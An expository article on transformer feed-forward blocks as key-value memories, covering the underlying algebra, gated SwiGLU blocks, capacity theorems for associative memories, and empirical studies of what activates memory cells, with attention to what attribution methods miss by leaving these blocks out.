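# Feed-forward layers as key-value memories in transformers, and what attribution methods lose by leaving them out

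## What a feed-forward block does and what attribution asks

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. Given some text, a transformer computes the probability that each word in its vocabulary comes next. It does this through a stack of layers, each with an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Many papers call the feed-forward block the MLP, for multi-layer perceptron. Together, these blocks hold most of the model's parameters, the numbers learned during training.

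*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposed that these blocks work as memories that detect patterns in the text so far and add a stored contribution to the prediction when a pattern appears. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, still lists retrieving facts among the things feed-forward blocks often do. Attribution is a separate line of work that scores each input word or internal component by its share in a model's output. Many attribution methods for transformers follow the attention blocks closely but leave out the feed-forward blocks.

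### One sentence through a layer

Before a transformer processes the unfinished sentence "Dogs like to chase", a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here each word is one token. The model looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, a vector of d numbers. The width d is the same throughout the model. It is 1,024 in the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues studied, and in the tens of thousands for large models according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

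From then on there is one running vector per position, four in this case. Elhage and colleagues call it the residual stream. Each block takes the running vector as its input, computes a new vector from it, and adds the result back:

h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(Norm(h′))

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the layer and h″ is the stream as it leaves. Each block only adds to the stream, so the final stream equals the embedding plus the output of every block. Much research on transformer internals relies on this sum because it lets researchers examine each block's contribution separately.

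Norm stands for normalization, which keeps the numbers in a range where training is stable. The standard version, LayerNorm, subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. Llama 2 and other later models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Neither operation is linear, because the divisor depends on the whole vector. But *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that treating the divisor as a constant for a given input leaves a linear map plus a fixed vector. Current models normalize before each block, as in the formulas above, while BERT, an older model that fills in masked words, normalizes after each addition and so rescales the whole stream.

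The attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. For the position of "chase", a head computes one weight for each position up to and including that one. The weights are positive and sum to one. The head then multiplies the vectors at those positions by learned matrices, takes their weighted sum, and adds it to the stream at "chase". A head that puts most of its weight on "Dogs" could in this way bring over the information that the subject is a dog. (Attention has "keys" and "values" of its own, from which it computes the weights and the sum. They are different objects from the keys and values of the memory view.)

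Next comes the feed-forward block. In its classic form, leaving out constant terms, it is

FF(x) = f(xW₁)W₂

The matrix W₁ turns the d numbers of x into a longer list, usually of 4d numbers, with one for each hidden unit (also called a neuron). The function f applies to each number separately. W₂ then turns the list into a vector of width d, which the block adds to the stream. Geva and colleagues regard each hidden unit as a memory cell, with its input weights in W₁ as the key and its output weights in W₂ as the value.

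The block applies the same matrices at every position, and its only input at "chase" is the vector at that position. That vector already contains whatever attention brought over from "Dogs", so the block's output can still depend on context. For example, a hidden unit can become active for the combination of dogs and chasing and stay inactive for either alone.

After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream at the final position and multiplies it by the output matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The products are the logits, raw scores that a softmax function turns into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability, so only the differences between logits matter. If "cats" has the highest logit, it is the model's most probable next word. If the divisor of the final normalization is held constant, the logit of "cats" is a sum with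 one term for each attention head, one for each feed-forward block and one for the embedding, because matrix multiplication distributes over addition.

### The function in the middle

Without f, W₁ and W₂ would multiply out to a single matrix, so the two-matrix design would be pointless. The original transformer used ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and sets negative ones to zero, so each hidden unit is either off or on to some positive degree. BERT uses GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Under GELU, 3 stays almost 3, 1 becomes 0.84, and −1 becomes −0.16, and the output never falls much below −0.16 for any input.

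Most current language models use a gated block. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried several, among them SwiGLU:

FF(x) = (Swish(xW_gate) ⊗ xW_up)W_down

Swish(z) is z times the logistic function of z, and its curve looks much like GELU's. The sign ⊗ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Each hidden unit now has two sets of input weights, and its activity is the product of the two results. This activity can be strongly positive or strongly negative, whereas the outputs of ReLU and GELU are never strongly negative.

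Shazeer compared the variants in a model with 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers, trained to fill in missing stretches of text, and kept the parameters and computation equal. After 524,288 training steps, the log-perplexity on unseen text (lower is better) was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.679 with GELU and 1.636 with SwiGLU. In shorter runs, repeated to measure chance variation, the spread was 0.010 or less, so the gain is probably real. It seems to come more from the gate than from the smooth curve, since a gated block with no activation function, only the product of two linear maps, reached 1.648. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted SwiGLU. Its adoption complicates the memory view, because Geva and colleagues developed that view on a ReLU model, where each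 cell has one key and an activity that is never negative.

### Where the parameters are

In the classic design, attention has four d × d matrices in each layer, or 4d² parameters, and the feed-forward block has two d × 4d matrices, or 8d². This is why people often say that feed-forward blocks hold two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. That fraction excludes the embedding table and the output matrix, which make up a large share of the parameters in small models.

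Gating adds a third matrix. Shazeer cut the number of hidden units by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to bring the block back to 8d² parameters. Other designs keep the full 4d hidden units. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) describes one such model, with about one billion parameters in total and 12d² in each gated block. Its attention has 2.5d² parameters per layer, fewer than the classic kind, because groups of heads share some of their matrices. The feed-forward blocks therefore hold 83% of the parameters in the layers, and about half of those in the whole model, counting the embedding table and output matrix.

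Feed-forward blocks hold an even larger share of the parameters in mixture-of-experts models. These models replace the feed-forward block in some or all layers with many parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router. For each token, the router scores the experts, and the layer runs only the few with the highest scores and sums their outputs, weighted by score. All tokens use the same attention parameters. *Tying the Loop* (2026) reports 128 experts in Qwen3, 256 in DeepSeek-V3 and 384 in Kimi-K2, all large open-weight models.

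| Design of the layer | Attention | Feed-forward | Feed-forward share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic, 4d hidden units | 4d² | 8d² | 67% |
| Gated, hidden units cut by a third | 4d² | 8d² | 67% |
| Gated, 4d hidden units, shared attention matrices | 2.5d² | 12d² | 83% |
| The same with 27 experts | 2.5d² | 324d² | 99% |

The last row overstates the feed-forward share for any one token. With two of the 27 experts running, the active feed-forward parameters are 24d², or 91% of the active parameters in that layer, which is still a larger share than in the classic design. Leaving the block out of an attribution therefore needs some justification, although a block could hold most of the weights and still have little effect on a given prediction.

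### What attribution asks

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define attribution relative to a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image or a vector of zeros. For a model F, an input x with n parts and a baseline x′, an attribution is a list of n numbers, one for the contribution of each part. It is complete if the numbers add up exactly to the difference the input makes:

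a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′)

Simple attribution methods can fail completeness. One such method scores an input by multiplying its value by the slope of the output with respect to it. Sundararajan and colleagues give the counterexample f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2. The output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. But the function is flat at 2, so the slope is zero and x gets no credit, even though it is the only input and therefore caused the whole change.

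Completeness also doesn't determine a single attribution. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline sets both to 0, and the actual inputs are 1 and 3, so the output is 1. Integrated gradients, the method Sundararajan and colleagues propose, averages the slope along a straight path from baseline to input and gives all the credit to the first input, which limits the output. An older rule from the economics of cost sharing changes the inputs from 0 to their actual values one at a time, averages each input's effect over the possible orders, and gives each half the credit. Both attributions are complete, and even Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between them somewhat subjective.

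Attribution scores should also be faithful, meaning that they match what the model actually computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The system would help users make better decisions even though all its explanations would be false. They therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. The usual test is erasure, which involves deleting the highest-scoring words and checking that the prediction changes, or deleting the lowest-scoring words and checking that it does not. However, an input with words deleted may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason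 alone, a problem Sundararajan and colleagues had already noted for images. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful on every input, so they call for measuring degrees of faithfulness instead.

Input attribution scores the words of the input. For "Dogs like to chase", it gives four numbers, one for each word's share of the logit of "cats". Component attribution scores parts of the model, such as an attention head, a feed-forward block or a single hidden unit. The simplest way to score a component is to multiply its output by the column of the output matrix for "cats", which gives the term the component adds to the logit. Another way is to replace the component's output with its output on a different text and measure how much the prediction changes.

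These two ways of scoring a component can disagree. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) traces credit backwards through GPT-2 small on sentences where the model must work out which of two people receives a drink. Components in the first layer got equally high credit on these sentences and on matched controls without the task. The later components that earlier interventions had tied to the task got much less credit on the controls. So a component that contributes a lot on the task may contribute as much on nearly any text.

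Neither kind of attribution follows directly from the other. Knowing that the feed-forward block in layer 10 raised the logit of "cats" does not tell us whether "Dogs" or "chase" was the reason. To find out, we have to trace the credit back through f, but contributions passed through f separately need not add up to its output. Suppose "Dogs" contributes 3 to the input of a hidden unit and "to" contributes −2. ReLU turns the total of 1 into 1, but applied to the two contributions separately it gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3. Attention rollout avoids this difficulty by leaving the block out and scoring words by multiplying attention weights from layer to layer. But Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, point out that a block which never mixes positions can still change how much each word counts.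 Its input already mixes contributions from different words, and f can amplify one word's contribution and suppress another's.

Elhage and colleagues built most of their framework on models with only attention blocks, partly because they had "much less success in understanding MLP layers". That leaves open whether feed-forward blocks store patterns and retrieve them when the text matches, and how much of a prediction goes unexplained, or gets credited to the wrong words, when an explanation leaves these blocks out.

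## The algebra that turns a feed-forward block into a memory

The view of feed-forward blocks as memories begins with an exact rewriting of their formula, which takes a few lines. The rewriting works for any weights, so it cannot by itself show what a trained block contains.

### From two matrices to a sum over cells

In the classic block, FF(x) = f(xW₁)W₂, let K be the transpose of W₁, so that its row kᵢ is the key of hidden unit i, and let V be another name for W₂, whose row vᵢ is the value of the same unit. The formula becomes

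FF(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

The product xKᵀ is a list of dot products, one per hidden unit, and each measures how well x matches that unit's key. The function f turns each match into a memory coefficient, mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ). Multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix adds up the rows of the matrix, each weighted by its number, and therefore

FF(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

with one term for each memory cell. Constant terms change little. A constant inside f shifts the level at which a cell becomes active, and a constant outside f adds the same vector on every input.

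Geva and colleagues set this beside the neural memory that Sukhbaatar, Szlam, Weston and Fergus proposed in 2015. That memory compares a query x with a list of keys and returns a weighted average of the matching values:

Memory(x) = softmax(xKᵀ)V

The only difference is the function in the middle. Softmax raises e to the power of each match and divides by the total, so the coefficients are always positive and sum to one, which ReLU does not ensure. For the input x = (1, 2) and three cells, the two functions give the following:

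| Key | Value | Match with x | ReLU coefficient | Softmax coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0.71 |
| (−1, 0) | (5, 5) | −1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Output | | | (2, 2) | (0.69, 0.88) |

With ReLU, the output is 1 × (2, 0) + 2 × (0, 1). The third cell adds nothing because its key points away from x. With softmax, that cell has a weight of only 0.04, but its value is large enough that it supplies about a quarter of the output's first entry.

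Without normalization, adding a cell does not change the coefficients of the others. If we add a fourth cell with key (1, 1), its match is 3. The ReLU coefficients of the other cells stay at 1, 2 and 0, while their softmax coefficients drop to about a third of what they were. A ReLU block can also leave the residual stream unchanged. The input (0, −1) has no positive match with any of the three original keys, so the block adds a vector of zeros. The softmax memory must still return a mixture of its values, here (2.96, 2.27), even though none of its keys match well.

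Many cells can also be active at once. Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 cells in a layer of their model. Such a block adds up hundreds of partial matches instead of picking out one entry as a dictionary does, and the sum may not resemble any of the values that went into it.

### Where the idea came from

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, and an appendix in an early version of the paper puts the formulas for attention and the feed-forward block side by side. It describes the feed-forward block as attention over parameters. Ordinary attention computes its keys and values from the text, whereas those in the feed-forward block are fixed weights that the model learned in training.

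They also tested the comparison in an English-to-German translation model by replacing every feed-forward block with attention heads whose keys and values were trained parameters, keeping the total number of parameters the same. The ordinary model had a BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations) of 25.8. The replacement scored 25.5 with 1,536 key-value pairs per head and 25.9 with 512, but took 16 hours to train instead of 12. So a softmax memory can work about as well as a feed-forward block, at least in a small translation model.

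Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, removed the feed-forward blocks and gave each attention head a set of trained key-value pairs, called persistent vectors, in addition to the pairs it computes from the text. A single softmax divides the attention weight among both kinds of pair. On Wikipedia text predicted one character at a time, their model with 114 million parameters reached 1.08 bits per character, compared with 1.07 for a transformer with 209 million. Without persistent vectors, the model performed poorly. A transformer that kept its feed-forward blocks but used softmax in place of ReLU did worse than the merged design, so the gain didn't come from softmax alone.

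Geva and colleagues credit this work with the observation but point out that it reveals little about feed-forward blocks in ordinary transformers. A model rebuilt around an explicit memory shows that a memory is good enough for the task, but not that the original block was using its cells as one. Their contribution was to look for the texts that activate each cell in an ordinary trained model.

### Gated blocks

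In gated blocks the coefficient takes a different form, which *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) gives for the cells of Llama and OLMo. If g holds the gate weights of a cell and k its other input weights, the memory coefficient is

m = Swish(x · g) × (x · k)

and the cell adds m times its value to the residual stream, as before. Google's Gemma models use GELU in place of Swish. The output is still a sum of coefficients times values, so the derivation survives. What changes is the meaning of a coefficient.

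A gated cell can add its value on some inputs and subtract it on others, whereas a ReLU cell can only add its value or contribute nothing. Suppose the input is again x = (1, 2), and a cell has gate weights (1, 0), input weights (0, −1) and value (2, 0). The gate reading is 1, which Swish turns into 0.73, and the other reading is −2. Multiplying these gives a coefficient of −1.46, so the cell adds (−2.92, 0), which is a subtraction of 1.46 times its value.

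This makes values harder to interpret on their own. If we flip the signs of both k and the value, the two minus signs cancel and the block computes the same function. So whether a gated cell promotes or suppresses the words its value favours also depends on the input weights. (In a ReLU block only the size is arbitrary, since doubling a key and halving its value changes nothing.) *Understanding Gated Neurons* therefore sorts cells by how all three weight vectors line up. Depletion neurons, one of its six classes, remove from the residual stream the direction that their gate detects, which is hard to describe as retrieving a stored item.

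### How many associations fit

If each cell held one association, such as from a country to its capital, the block that Geva's team studied would hold 4,096 associations, using 2,048 parameters for each. Some theoretical work assumes a literal memory of this sort. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) builds one with three cells for each pair of subject and answer, and assumes the embeddings are orthogonal (at right angles to each other). The construction is easy to analyse but wasteful.

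Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that a block can hold far more associations if they share cells. They assign a random d-dimensional unit vector e to each of N inputs, and a random vector u of the same kind to each possible output. The block has stored an association if, given e, it produces a vector that has a larger dot product with the correct u than with any other u.

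They start with a single matrix and no nonlinearity. For every association, they multiply the input vector and the output vector into a d × d table of products and add up the tables. Researchers call this the Hebbian rule. Given the input e, the resulting matrix returns

(e · e₁)u₁ + (e · e₂)u₂ + … + (e · e_N)u_N

where uᵢ is the correct output for eᵢ. The term for the right association has weight 1, because e matches itself perfectly. The other weights are small, around 1/√d, because random vectors in a space of many dimensions are nearly orthogonal. They are also positive about as often as negative, so their effects largely cancel, and the noise they add to any one score is around √N/d. The correct output therefore wins on every input as long as d² is larger than N times some power of log N. Since the matrix has d² parameters, it stores almost one association per parameter. With exactly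 orthogonal vectors it could store only d, because no more than d of them fit.

For a feed-forward block with m cells, the result is that md must be larger than N times a power of log N, so capacity again grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters. The proof idea matters more for the memory view than the formula does. The keys are random vectors that have nothing to do with the associations. The value of each cell is a sum over all N correct outputs, weighted by a function of how well the cell's key matches the corresponding input. When all m cells contribute, the sum comes close to the Hebbian formula with each dot product raised to a power, which makes the wrong matches much smaller and leaves the right one at 1. (The full proof also adjusts the random keys slightly.)

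The theorem assumes the following:

- The input and output vectors are random, independent and evenly spread over the sphere, and the block cannot change them.
- The function f is a polynomial of high enough degree, which ReLU and GELU are not.
- The width d is at least N^ε for some fixed ε above zero, and N is large. The smaller ε is, the higher the power of log N.
- The correct output only has to score highest, by however small a margin.

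Nichani and colleagues checked the result by training ReLU blocks with random vectors until accuracy reached 99%. The product md had to grow like N log N, consistent with the theory. They also proved that no method can do much better, since storing N random associations among M possible outputs takes about N log M bits. Setting md equal to N log N for a block with d = 1,024 and m = 4,096 gives about 330,000 associations, or about 80 per cell. This assumes a constant factor of 1, and the true constant could be larger or smaller.

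None of this shows that transformers store facts in the feed-forward block in particular. In the same work, one-layer transformers had to pick out a subject and a relation from among irrelevant tokens and return the answer. The attention matrices could store the answers instead, and trained models with more attention parameters needed fewer feed-forward parameters to reach nearly full accuracy.

Later work has narrowed the gap left by the logarithms. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) gives the Hebbian condition as d² well above N(log N)⁴. The best possible matrix does much better. As d grows, it can store all N associations if N log N is below d²/2 and cannot if it is above. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) derived this limit with methods from statistical physics in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, and *Sharp Capacity Thresholds* proved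 it. The Hebbian rule wastes capacity by giving correct outputs scores that vary widely, while the best matrix lifts each correct score just above the highest wrong scores. These limits are for linear maps, but a real block has a nonlinearity.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, studied a gated block, which is closer to those in current models, but left out its activation function, so each coefficient is a plain product of two readings. They proved that this block stores F facts with a number of parameters proportional to F log F when the vectors are evenly spread. If the vectors cluster, as they do in language models, it needs more parameters, by a factor that depends on how tightly they cluster. The best version of their construction needed 10 to 104 times fewer parameters than Nichani's for the same number of facts. It still needed 6 to 10 times more than a block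 trained by gradient descent, so training evidently finds arrangements that the theory does not yet describe.

Garcia and colleagues also dropped the assumption that the correct answer only has to score slightly higher than the others. In a transformer, the query that attention passes to the block is slightly wrong, because it includes traces of other words. When they inserted fact-storing blocks into a one-layer transformer, accuracy stayed low until the correct answers won by a clear margin. They regard the overall result as evidence against the idea that each neuron stores one fact, since that would imply a lower capacity than language models have in practice. Their analysis covers hand-built blocks in one-layer models, so it shows what is possible in a trained model but not whether trained models work this way.

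### A memory of the training data

*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) describes a different kind of memory, in which the keys are the training examples. This description applies to any linear layer, so a classic feed-forward block contains two such memories, one for each matrix.

When gradient descent processes a training example, it changes the layer's matrix by the product of two vectors. One is the layer's input xₜ. The other is an error signal eₜ, the direction in which the layer's output should move to reduce the loss, scaled by the learning rate. After T examples the matrix is its starting value W₀ plus T such products, and its output on a new input x is

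xW₀ + (x · x₁)e₁ + (x · x₂)e₂ + … + (x · x_T)e_T

The layer is thus equivalent to attention without softmax, with the new input as the query, every past input as a key and every past error signal as a value. The mathematics dates from the 1960s. Irie's team expressed it in terms of attention and measured the weights x · xₜ in small networks.

In one experiment they trained a network with two hidden layers to recognize handwritten digits and recorded all 384,000 inputs that each layer received. For every test image they added up the weights on the training images of each digit. When the network was right, the digit with the highest total matched its answer 75% of the time in the first layer and 85% in the last. When it was wrong, the figures were 50% and 60%. In a small language model (a recurrent network, not a transformer), the training passages with the most weight for a passage about a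 warship were about other warships.

The formula also gives an unusual account of forgetting. A network trained on digits and then on pictures of clothing fell from 97% to 45% accuracy on digits. Every digit example is still a term in the sum, but digit images also match some of the clothing examples, whose error signals interfere. In one case, a clear "1" matched many pictures of dresses, which shared an output label with the digit 3, and the network answered 3.

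These keys differ from those of memory cells. A block has a fixed number of cells, but the dual form gains a key-value pair with every training example, which makes it impractical for large models. It also requires a record of the inputs from training, so nobody can apply it retroactively to a finished model. It is exact only for plain gradient descent. Adam, a common optimizer for language models, rescales each weight's update separately, so the change from one example is no longer a simple product of an input and an error signal.

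### What the algebra leaves open

The output of every two-layer network of this form is a sum of coefficients times values, including when the network is an image classifier or has random, untrained weights. If having keys and values in this sense were enough to make a network a memory, an untrained network would be a memory too.

A theorem by Garcia and colleagues makes the problem sharper. Feed a block any set of F inputs x₁, …, x_F and record its outputs y₁, …, y_F. Its output on a new input z is then exactly

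(1/F)(K(x₁, z)y₁ + … + K(x_F, z)y_F)

where K(xᵢ, z) measures the similarity between the hidden activity on xᵢ and on z, after a correction for how hidden units vary together across the F inputs. So the block looks like a memory of those F examples. But the only condition is that the examples be varied enough for the correction to exist. They need not come from the training data, and random vectors would usually do. The same block is therefore a "memory" of countless different sets of examples, most of which it never encountered in training.

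The nonlinearity f makes it reasonable to examine cells one at a time. Without f, we could mix the hidden units in any reversible way, undo the mixing in the second matrix, and get the same function from different keys and values. With ReLU, most such mixing changes what the block computes, although we can still reorder or rescale the cells. Even so, an individual cell may not hold a recognizable pattern.

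Two feed-forward blocks of the form f(xKᵀ)V can store associations in very different ways. In *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, Wang and Sato (2025) set the weights of a small transformer by hand so that its feed-forward block has one cell for each word in the vocabulary. The key is the word's embedding, and the value encodes the log probability of every word that could follow. If the current word is "neural", its cell becomes active, the others stay close to zero, and the value favours "network". Anyone could read the whole table from the weights. In the construction by Nichani and colleagues, the keys are random and each value mixes all the associations. That block also retrieves the right answers, but reading a single cell would reveal almost nothing. Finding out which construction a trained transformer resembles therefore requires examining its weights and activations.

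## What the keys and values of trained models look like

Researchers usually interpret a memory cell's key by collecting the texts on which the cell's memory coefficient is highest and looking for something the texts have in common. They usually interpret its value by multiplying it by the model's output matrix and seeing which words get the highest scores.

### What activates a key

In their 2020 study, Geva and colleagues used a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters and ReLU blocks. It was trained on WikiText-103, which contains over 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text. The model has 65,536 cells, and they sampled ten from each layer, 160 in total. For each sampled cell, they computed the memory coefficient on every prefix of every sentence in the training text. (The sentence "I love dogs" has three prefixes: "I", "I love" and "I love dogs".) Graduate students in language processing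 then read the 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients for each cell. They noted any pattern that occurred in at least three of the prefixes and marked it as shallow, such as a repeated word, or semantic, such as a shared topic.

The students found at least one pattern for every key, with an average of 3.6 per key, and the patterns covered 65–80% of the prefixes. In layers 1 to 9 most patterns were shallow, and often the prefixes ended in the same word. For example, one key in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards, more patterns were semantic. A key in layer 13 responded to text that breaks off inside a time range, as in "between 3 pm and 7", and one in layer 16 responded to text about television shows.

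Geva's team also ran a test that needed no human labels. For each of 1,600 cells, they took the top 50 prefixes, deleted the first, the last or a random token from each prefix, and measured the change in the cell's coefficient. Deleting the last token had the largest effect, but the effect was smaller in the upper layers. This fits the students' labels, since a cell that responds to a topic should depend less on the last token.

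The 25 prefixes published for one cell in layer 5 give a better idea of what a "pattern" is. Of these, 21 end in the word "press", but its meaning varies, from players who press a button to a post-game press conference and a wrestling move called the Gorilla press. The annotator also recorded a second pattern, news and journalism, which covers four prefixes, three of which also end in "press". Three prefixes fit neither pattern. Two of those end in "switched", but a pattern needs at least three prefixes.

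Finding a pattern for every key is hard to judge without a baseline. Students might also find patterns in the 25 prefixes that score highest on a random direction, and Geva's team did not report such a test. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) made a similar comparison in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, using the ten sentences that scored highest on each of 25 units of BERT and on each of 33 random directions, plus 29 sets of ten random sentences. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for units, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random sets. Similar sentences have similar vectors in BERT, so the top sentences in almost any direction will resemble each other.

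The patterns also depended on the collection of text. For one unit, the top sentences from a question-and-answer site were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date, and those from novels described people taking objects from a pocket or case. Across four collections, Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 different patterns per unit. Their units were entries of BERT's final-layer vector. Memory cells may have more consistent patterns, because the nonlinearity acts on each cell separately, which isn't true of entries of the stream. But all of Geva's prefixes came from Wikipedia, so the students' labels may describe only part of what activates the keys.

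Some cells have no textual pattern to find. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, examined OPT, a family of ReLU models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In some early layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the cells were never active on over 20 million tokens of varied text. Other cells responded to position. The second layer of the smallest model has ten cells that switch on and off at fixed positions, whatever the text, and together cover every position the model can handle. Voita and colleagues conclude that the memory view does not cover everything these blocks do. That seems right if a memory has to store patterns of text, although a positional cell still fits the formula from the previous section, with a key that matches position information. OPT adds a position vector to the residual stream at the start. Most current models encode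 position inside attention instead, so they may have fewer positional cells.

### Below the top of the range

A cell's 25 highest-scoring prefixes make up roughly one in four million of the prefixes in the training text. A typical input activates hundreds of cells per layer, most of them presumably far below their maximum, so a label based on those 25 prefixes may not describe what a cell does on ordinary text.

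Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) tested this in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* on 150 cells of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with gated blocks. They compared descriptions from an automated pipeline that starts from each cell's top texts with descriptions from their own method. Their method splits a cell's input weights into several directions and has a language model describe each direction from the words and texts that match it best. A language model then judged which description better explained why the cell was active on a given text. On texts ranked between 100 and 500 by the cell's activity, the descriptions from their own method won 63–69% of the comparisons. On the top 100 texts, they nearly tied with a simpler baseline that combined top texts with the words that best match the input weights. So descriptions based only on top texts seem to explain a cell less well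 as its activity falls, and even rank 500 is close to the top of a cell's range.

A unit's level of activity can also indicate which subject it is responding to. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, recorded how strongly units of Llama 3.2 3B responded to news articles on different subjects. For the units that responded most, activity on each subject followed its own bell-shaped distribution, with limited overlap between subjects. One unit had middling activity on articles about microprocessors, higher activity on technology articles with a business angle, and lower activity on articles that mixed technology with sport or world affairs. If memory cells behave like this, a single label per cell would be wrong even for a cell that clearly responds most to one subject. But they studied entries of the residual stream, not memory cells, and the overlap was larger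 for units that responded less.

### Several patterns in one cell

According to the survey by Barez and colleagues, single neurons often respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so must spread them over shared neurons. The constructions in the previous section that store many associations per cell do something similar.

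Avrahamy and colleagues tried to separate the patterns. They started from a cell's gate weights and searched for a nearby direction that strongly favoured a few words of the vocabulary and had little effect on the rest. They called this direction a vocabulary channel. They then masked its words and searched again, 50 times in total. A simpler procedure, which took the top words of the original weights, masked them and repeated, did no better than chance.

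In one test, a language model wrote neutral texts and texts matching a channel's description. The cell was significantly more active on the matching texts for 46–71% of the channels, depending on the model and layer, compared with 17–25% for random descriptions. In another test, Avrahamy's team took the texts that activated a cell most and assigned each text to its best-aligned channel. Removing that channel from the gate weights brought the cell's activity close to zero, while removing a different one barely changed it. Part of this result follows from how they assigned the texts, since the best-aligned channel probably supplies much of the activity.

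In a third test, a judge picked the right channel description for a text out of five 49–60% of the time, against 20% by chance. These cells seem to combine several separable patterns. But even with 50 channels per cell, the judge could not match a large share of the texts that activated the cell most to a channel.

### How far back a trigger reaches

Lists of prefixes are laborious to collect and label, and *MemoryLLM* (2026) points out another difficulty with them. Attention has already mixed earlier words into the vector that a key is compared with, so the same word can be represented by quite different vectors, and we cannot tell from the prefix alone which part of it the key matched.

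Arora, Wu and colleagues (*ADAG*, 2026) measured how far back in a text the tokens that influence a cell's activity are. They picked 128 cells at random from every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and ran the model on the first 128 tokens of 1,000 web documents. For each cell, they took the 20 texts with the strongest positive activity and the 20 with the strongest negative activity, and used gradients to divide the cell's activity among the tokens. The 8 preceding tokens explained the activity well only in the first three layers. In higher layers, tokens further back accounted for more and more of it.

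This matters because people tend to look for the pattern in the last few words before the activation. Geva et al.'s deletion test had already suggested that the last word matters less in upper layers, but their model processed one sentence at a time, which limited how far back a trigger could be.

The measurement leaves out the special token at the start of every text. That token is always the same, so it can't explain why a cell responds to one text more than another. In later layers it received most of the attribution, probably because attention heads often put their weight on it when no other token has useful information. The reported shares for those layers therefore describe less than half of the total attribution. They also depend on the rule used to pass credit through nonlinearities, and another rule could give different distances.

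For each prediction in 100 documents, Arora and colleagues also found the cell in each layer that contributed most to the correct next token. In the first layer, this cell was at an earlier position more than half the time. In those cases, its contribution reached the prediction through attention and later blocks, which can transform it, so the words that its value favours when multiplied directly by the output matrix may have little to do with its effect.

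### Reading values as words

Multiplying a value by the output matrix is an example of vocabulary projection. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, give the reasoning behind it. Let e_w be the column of the output matrix for the word w. If we read a prediction directly from the residual stream h, the probability of w is proportional to exp(h · e_w). Adding a cell's contribution m·v changes this to

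exp((h + m·v) · e_w) = exp(h · e_w) × exp(m × (v · e_w))

so the cell multiplies the word's score by exp(m × (v · e_w)), before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The dot product v · e_w depends only on the weights. For example, if it is 0.5 and the coefficient is 2, the score goes up by a factor of e, about 2.7. As long as m is positive, the input changes how strongly the cell favours its words but not their order. In a gated block m can be negative, which reverses the order. The formula also ignores the final normalization, though Geva's team checked that their findings held with it.

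In the 2020 study, Geva and colleagues used this projection to test whether a value predicts the word that follows its key's pattern. For every cell, they took the prefix with the highest coefficient and compared its actual next word with the value's top word. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but agreement rose from layer 11, reaching 3.5%. A word picked at random from the vocabulary would match 0.0004% of the time.

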